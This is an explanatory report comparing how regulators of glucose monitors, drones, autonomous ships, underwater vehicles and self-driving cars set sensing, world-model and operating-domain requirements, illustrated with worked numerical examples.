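The lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval must exceed these percentages, so the sensor's results in the study must be higher still. Suppose 87% of a sensor's low readings are within 15 mg/dL. The lower end is about 85.3% with 1,000 independent readings, so the sensor passes, but about 83.1% with 200, so it fails. Readings from the same patient are not independent, so a real study needs more readings than this calculation suggests.

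Some errors could make the pump do the opposite of what the patient needs, and the FDA sets separate limits on them. In the study, no reading below 70 mg/dL may coincide with a blood value above 180, and no reading above 180 with a blood value below 70. At most 1% of readings may show glucose rising by more than 1 mg/dL a minute when it is really falling by more than 2, and the same limit applies in the other direction.

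Sensor errors matter most when glucose is close to low, because there is little time to correct them. A person with very low glucose can become confused or lose consciousness, and the pump can't remove insulin it has already delivered. If glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute, it takes about 10 minutes to drop from 75 to 54, a level that doctors treat as serious. The sensor provides only two readings in that time. At the same rate, a drop from 250 to 54 takes 98 minutes, which allows 19 readings. A falsely high reading at 250 can also lead to an overdose, but the system then has time to detect the fall and stop the insulin.

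FDA's thresholds only partly reflect this danger, because they group results by the sensor's reading rather than the blood value. If a patient's glucose is 60 and the sensor reports 175, the result falls in the middle band, which has the weakest requirement for close agreement. The ban on opposite errors doesn't apply, because the reading is not above 180. The error exceeds the 40% limit, but just under 1% of readings in that band may do so. At 288 readings a day, that could be nearly three a day. The thresholds don't limit how many of these errors can occur in a row, and three in a row would give the pump wrong readings for a quarter of an hour.

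Other parts of the regulation set no numerical limits. The manufacturer must show that gaps in the data won't stop a connected device from working as intended, but FDA doesn't specify how long a gap may last. The sensor must also work acceptably when the patient has taken medicines or supplements that could interfere with it, and the manufacturer must prevent anyone from using a disposable sensor beyond its approved life. The label has to report accuracy in five glucose ranges, the frequency and duration of gaps, and how many alerts were correct, false or missed. Pump designers can use this information to decide whether the sensor is good enough for their software.

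FDA regulates the dosing software separately, without a comparable table of accuracies. Developers have to justify the software's decisions with clinical evidence, and the agency judges whether that evidence is adequate. The accuracy figures therefore apply where one company's product passes data to another's.

### Keeping a drone clear of other aircraft

*System elements required to guarantee the reliability, availability and integrity* points out that current air traffic management centres on piloted aircraft, in which people make the main decisions. Pilots must watch for other aircraft and keep "well clear" of them. They could judge the distance themselves, but the designers of a detect-and-avoid system for drones needed a definition that software could calculate.

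RTCA, an American organisation that develops aviation standards, supplied one in DO-365, its standard for detect-and-avoid systems on larger drones. In cruising flight, a drone is no longer well clear of another aircraft if three conditions hold at once. The two are within 450 feet (137 metres) of each other vertically, they are on course to pass within 4,000 feet (1,219 metres) horizontally, and a measure of the time left is 35 seconds or less. This measure is

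*τ* = (*r*² − *D*²)/(*rc*),

where *r* is the horizontal distance between them, *c* is the speed at which it is shrinking, and *D* is 4,000 feet. It reaches zero at a distance of 4,000 feet, not at the point of collision, so an aircraft that approaches slowly still counts as too close once it is within that distance.

The range the sensors need follows from this definition. Suppose a drone and a light aircraft are flying straight towards each other at a combined speed of 300 knots, or 154 metres a second. With *τ* = 35 seconds, the formula gives a distance of about 5.7 kilometres. The remote pilot also needs time to read the display, perhaps speak to air traffic control, and turn the drone. Under DO-365, the alert that calls for a manoeuvre should therefore come, on average, at least 55 seconds before the two lose this separation. They close another 8.5 kilometres in that time, so the system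 must be tracking the other aircraft from about 14 kilometres away. If the software needs 10 seconds to confirm a track, the system must detect the aircraft 1.5 kilometres farther out.

The same geometry determines how accurately the system must measure changes in bearing. An aircraft on a collision course stays at a constant bearing, while one that will pass at a distance *m* shifts its bearing at about *mc*/*r*² radians a second. For an aircraft 14 kilometres away that will pass 4,000 feet to one side, this is about 0.05 degrees a second. If the measurement error is larger than this, the system can't distinguish the aircraft from one that will hit the drone. It then has to alert the pilot to harmless traffic or use up some of the 55 seconds waiting for better data.

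Aircraft with transponders broadcast data that help the drone locate them, but it needs radar or another sensor of its own to find the rest. A radar with a range of 14 kilometres is heavy for a smaller drone. A later edition of DO-365 has a smaller zone for aircraft without transponders, with a horizontal distance of 2,200 feet and no 35-second threshold, which reduces the necessary tracking range to about 9 kilometres at the same closing speed. The committee made this reduction possible by relaxing its definition of safe separation, which can be reasonable if simulated encounters show that the smaller zone is safe enough. Even a precise sensor requirement therefore depends on a judgement about acceptable risk.

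For small drones, ASTM International's standard F3442 instead limits the outcome, using a risk ratio. This is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the collision-avoidance system divided by the probability without it. A near collision means coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The ratio may be at most 0.18 for encounters with aircraft that broadcast their position and 0.30 for encounters with those that don't. If a set of simulated encounters would lead to 100 near collisions without the system, the system must reduce them to at most 18 or 30, respectively. Developers can meet the limit with a longer-range sensor or a drone that turns faster. But the ratio doesn't depend on how often encounters happen, so a drone that meets the limit could still be unacceptable next to a busy airfield.

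### Learned components in aircraft

A neural network that finds aircraft in camera images might meet such a limit in tests, but regulators also want to know whether its results will hold outside them. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore wants evidence about how the network was developed, including its requirements, training data and operational design domain (ODD). Christensen and colleagues explain that EASA's definition of an ODD resembles the one for cars but applies to any AI-based system, and by extension to each learned component. The ODD consists of a taxonomy, which lists the parameters and their ranges, and an ontology, which describes how the parameters affect each other, such as how an aircraft's landing speed depends on weather and visibility.

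EASA moved from guidance towards formal requirements in November 2025, when it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, and invited comments until February 2026. The proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them, so it would not by itself provide a route to approval for a drone that makes all its own decisions. Until final requirements take effect, developers must agree with EASA on what evidence is acceptable for each project.

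SAE International and EUROCAE, an American and a European standards body, have been writing a joint standard for developing aircraft systems that contain machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It was still a draft when EASA opened its consultation. The standard is meant to describe a process that regulators could accept as evidence. It would not set a limit on how many aircraft a detector may miss, because that depends on how the detections are used. A developer would still have to derive that limit from a separation requirement like RTCA's.

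### What a ship's look-out must establish

Ships have had a rule about information for much longer. The international collision regulations (COLREG) require every vessel to keep a proper look-out at all times, by sight, hearing and every other suitable means available, so that the crew can fully appraise the situation and the risk of collision. Under another rule, crews must not make assumptions from "scanty" information, especially from radar. They must also treat an approaching vessel whose compass bearing hardly changes as a collision risk, for the same geometrical reason as with the drone.

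A look-out has to interpret what is visible as well as detect it. At night, a green light above a white one means that a vessel is trawling, and an ordinary powered ship must keep out of its way. An autonomous ship's camera has to detect both lights, and its software has to recognise what they mean and apply the rule. If the software registers only "vessel ahead", the ship may wait for the trawler to give way.

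In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), which covers autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships. The code defines situational awareness as perceiving the surroundings and the condition of the ship's systems, understanding what they mean, and predicting how they will change. The navigation system should continuously monitor and analyse all the information needed for safe navigation and predict what will happen. The navigation chapter specifies no detection range, error rate or update interval. Developers and the country that registers the ship have to agree on how to evaluate the ship, aiming to make it as safe as a conventional one.

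This approach suits ships from small coastal carriers to large tankers, but it leaves a lot to each country's maritime authority. For example, The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* reports that most autonomous navigation systems cannot yet evaluate audible signals or radio calls, and that the code has no specific standard for this. The ship must still comply with COLREG, which requires a look-out by hearing. An authority that approves a ship without microphones would have to decide that something else, perhaps a person ashore who listens through the ship's equipment, serves the same purpose.

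The code is more precise about operating conditions. The ship as a whole has an operational envelope. Each autonomous system has its own ODD and should be able to check whether current conditions fall within it. Suppose fog takes a camera system outside its ODD. If radar can still support safe navigation, the ship is in a degraded state but may continue within its envelope. If it can't, the ship should enter a predefined fallback state, such as holding its position or anchoring. Depending on the risk assessment, the ship may need more than one independent fallback available at any time.

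Every ship also needs a human master, on board or ashore, who remains responsible and can intervene. The code requires that operators have enough time and information to establish situational awareness before they take control. This is more realistic at sea than on a road. IMO's manoeuvring standards normally allow a ship up to 15 times its length to stop, or 3 kilometres for a 200-metre ship. Stopping over that distance from 15 knots takes about 13 minutes if the ship slows evenly. An operator may have several minutes to understand the scene, but the system has to recognise the danger long before the ship reaches it.

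According to *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (IMO, 2026), IMO's code for autonomous ships took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, which would enter into force on 1 January 2032. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026) gives the code's scope as cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more and describes a trial phase in which countries will submit data on how the code works in practice. IMO plans to set up the framework for that phase in December 2026. The results could show whether a general requirement for situational awareness is enough or whether it needs specific figures.

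### An underwater vehicle that must know its own condition

IMO includes the condition of the ship's own systems in situational awareness. Knowing this condition can be as important as knowing the surroundings. The University of York publishes guidance from the ALADDIN project on fault diagnosis in marine vehicles, and its main example is an underwater vehicle that surveys the seabed at 6,000 metres, where nobody can inspect or repair it.

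Organisms that grow on the hull increase the vehicle's drag, which drains the battery faster. The vehicle has no sensor for this growth, but its software can estimate the drag from other measurements. A rise in drag in warm water suggests growth on the hull. Suppose the battery would normally last 100 hours and propulsion uses 60% of the power. If drag increases by 20% and the vehicle keeps its speed, total power use rises by 12% and the battery lasts only about 89 hours. After 80 hours, the vehicle has about 9 hours left instead of 20. A climb from 6,000 metres at half a metre a second takes more than 3 hours, so a vehicle that overestimates its remaining battery life could start the climb too late to return.

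The battery also ages, which changes the relation between its voltage and its remaining charge. A vehicle that relies on the original curve may therefore misjudge how much energy it has. The York guidance recommends that engineers list the critical parts, work out how each could fail, and decide what the vehicle should do in each case. For example, a vehicle with a critically low charge needs immediate recovery.

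Some faults appear only as small changes in many sensors at once, which human operators can easily miss. Software that learns the vehicle's normal behaviour may detect them. The ALADDIN project found that a network could diagnose faults accurately when trained on accurately labelled data, but warned that complete labelling can be too expensive or slow. It also considered physics-based models more suitable when data are scarce. A new vehicle has hardly any record of its own failures, so its designers may have to start with such a model and add learned diagnosis later.

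### Road rules: from fixed distances to safety cases

Road regulators have also set numerical requirements for sensors. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane-keeping, originally covered cars on motorways at up to 60 km/h and required them to detect objects up to at least 46 metres ahead. By the stopping calculation, a car at that speed needs about 31 metres to stop on a dry road but 55 on a slippery one. A car that could detect objects only 46 metres ahead would therefore have to drive slower than 60 km/h on a slippery road.

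Such a figure was practical because the regulation covered one manoeuvre on one type of road. A robotaxi also turns across traffic, passes parked vans and stops for school buses, and each of these requires different information. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, therefore calls for a safety case from developers. Koopman, who analysed the Cruise collision, led the drafting, and the third edition appeared in 2023. The standard lists topics for developers to address, including how they defined the ODD, how the vehicle recognises that it is leaving the ODD, what can impair the sensors, and which objects the perception software may misclassify. Developers choose their own performance limits and have to defend them. An assessor can reject a case that overlooks a listed topic, but the list can't include every hazard. UL 4600 is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

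The United Nations took a similar approach in its first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's forum on vehicle regulations approved them, and Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) dates the approval to 24 June 2026. The rules have two versions because countries belong to different international agreements. Countries such as the United States, Canada and China can put the first, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, into their own law. The second is a UN Regulation under which participating countries can accept each other's approvals. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle rules, lists it as No. 185, covering cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles.

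According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers need a safety management system, tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and a safety case that the vehicle can perform the whole driving task. They must also monitor vehicles in service. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* adds that manufacturers must provide evidence of "no unreasonable risk" and that the vehicles must record safety-relevant data. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the January draft, contrasts this approach with a single performance threshold. For perception, manufacturers must therefore show that the car detects what it needs to within its declared ODD, and must themselves justify the distances and error rates.

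Siddartha Khastgir, in University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), welcomes "uniform performance requirements" that don't depend on the technology or the use. Two authorities could still disagree about how much evidence is enough to show that a vehicle meets them. The UN group is writing guidance to reduce such differences, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a draft due for submission in September 2026. The rules were not yet in force in autumn 2026, but CTV News quotes a UN official who expected them to take effect in January 2027. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement by the international motoring federation FIA, calls them the beginning of an evolving framework and not a definitive validation of the technology.

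Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, which must aim for driverless cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The authorities can approve a car for particular places and circumstances, so its ODD becomes part of the approval. The Act doesn't specify how far the car's sensors must reach, but a careful driver slows down beside a parked van, so a car that didn't would fall short of that standard however accurate its camera was. The government sought evidence on the principles in 2025 and planned to put the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

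### Why the sectors differ

The table compares what each set of rules fixes with what it leaves to the developer.

| Sector | Sensing | World model | Operating context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine (US glucose monitors and dosing software) | Accuracy fixed by glucose range; limits on opposite readings and trends | Developer gives clinical evidence for the dosing software | Intended patients, sensor life, interfering substances |
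| Aviation (detect-and-avoid; EASA proposal) | Range and accuracy follow from a fixed separation and alert time | Tracks of other aircraft, good enough to meet the separation or risk limit | ODD for each learned component, under proposed rules |
| Ships (IMO code and COLREG) | All information necessary for safe navigation, including by hearing; no figures | Must interpret the situation and predict changes | Envelope for the ship and an ODD for each system |
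| Roads (UN rules, UL 4600, Britain) | Fixed range for automated lane-keeping; otherwise the developer justifies it | Developer justifies it in a safety case or against a careful driver | Developer declares the ODD; authorities may limit approval to it |

Sensing requirements differ mostly because the surroundings differ in structure. A glucose monitor measures one quantity. A laboratory can determine the true value, and the dangerous errors are known in advance. In open airspace, a drone mainly has to know where other aircraft are and how they are moving, and a standard can express this in numbers. A ship must interpret lights, sounds and the intentions of other crews. A city street contains so many kinds of object and behaviour that nobody can list every measurement a car will need.

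The time available also determines who can supply missing information. A car at 50 km/h needs about 3 seconds to stop on a dry road and the ship may need 13 minutes, while the drone has about 90 seconds between the alert and a possible collision. A ship's master or a drone's remote pilot may be able to correct a mistake, but a remote helper usually can't do so for a car that is already approaching a pedestrian. Having less time doesn't always lead to stricter fixed figures, since cars have the least time but not the strictest figures.

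A system that can stop safely needs to know less when something fails, but few of these systems can always do so. An insulin pump can stop for a short time, but a patient who depends on it will become ill without insulin. An aeroplane can't stop in the air, and some drones can hover only until their batteries run low. A ship without power drifts, perhaps towards rocks. A car can usually stop within seconds, so it can tolerate missing information more easily, but it may stop in the path of traffic.

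Road regulators could set more numerical requirements than they do. The distance at which a car detects a stationary vehicle in fog is nearly as easy to define as the accuracy of a glucose reading, and NHTSA has asked Tesla for such distances, but only after a series of crashes. A minimum detection distance for each speed and level of visibility would let authorities compare cars and reject inadequate sensors before anyone was hurt. It wouldn't specify which sensor to use, though manufacturers could object that it might favour one technology or soon be out of date. The minimum could only supplement a safety case, since a car might detect every school bus from far enough away and still drive past its extended stop arm.
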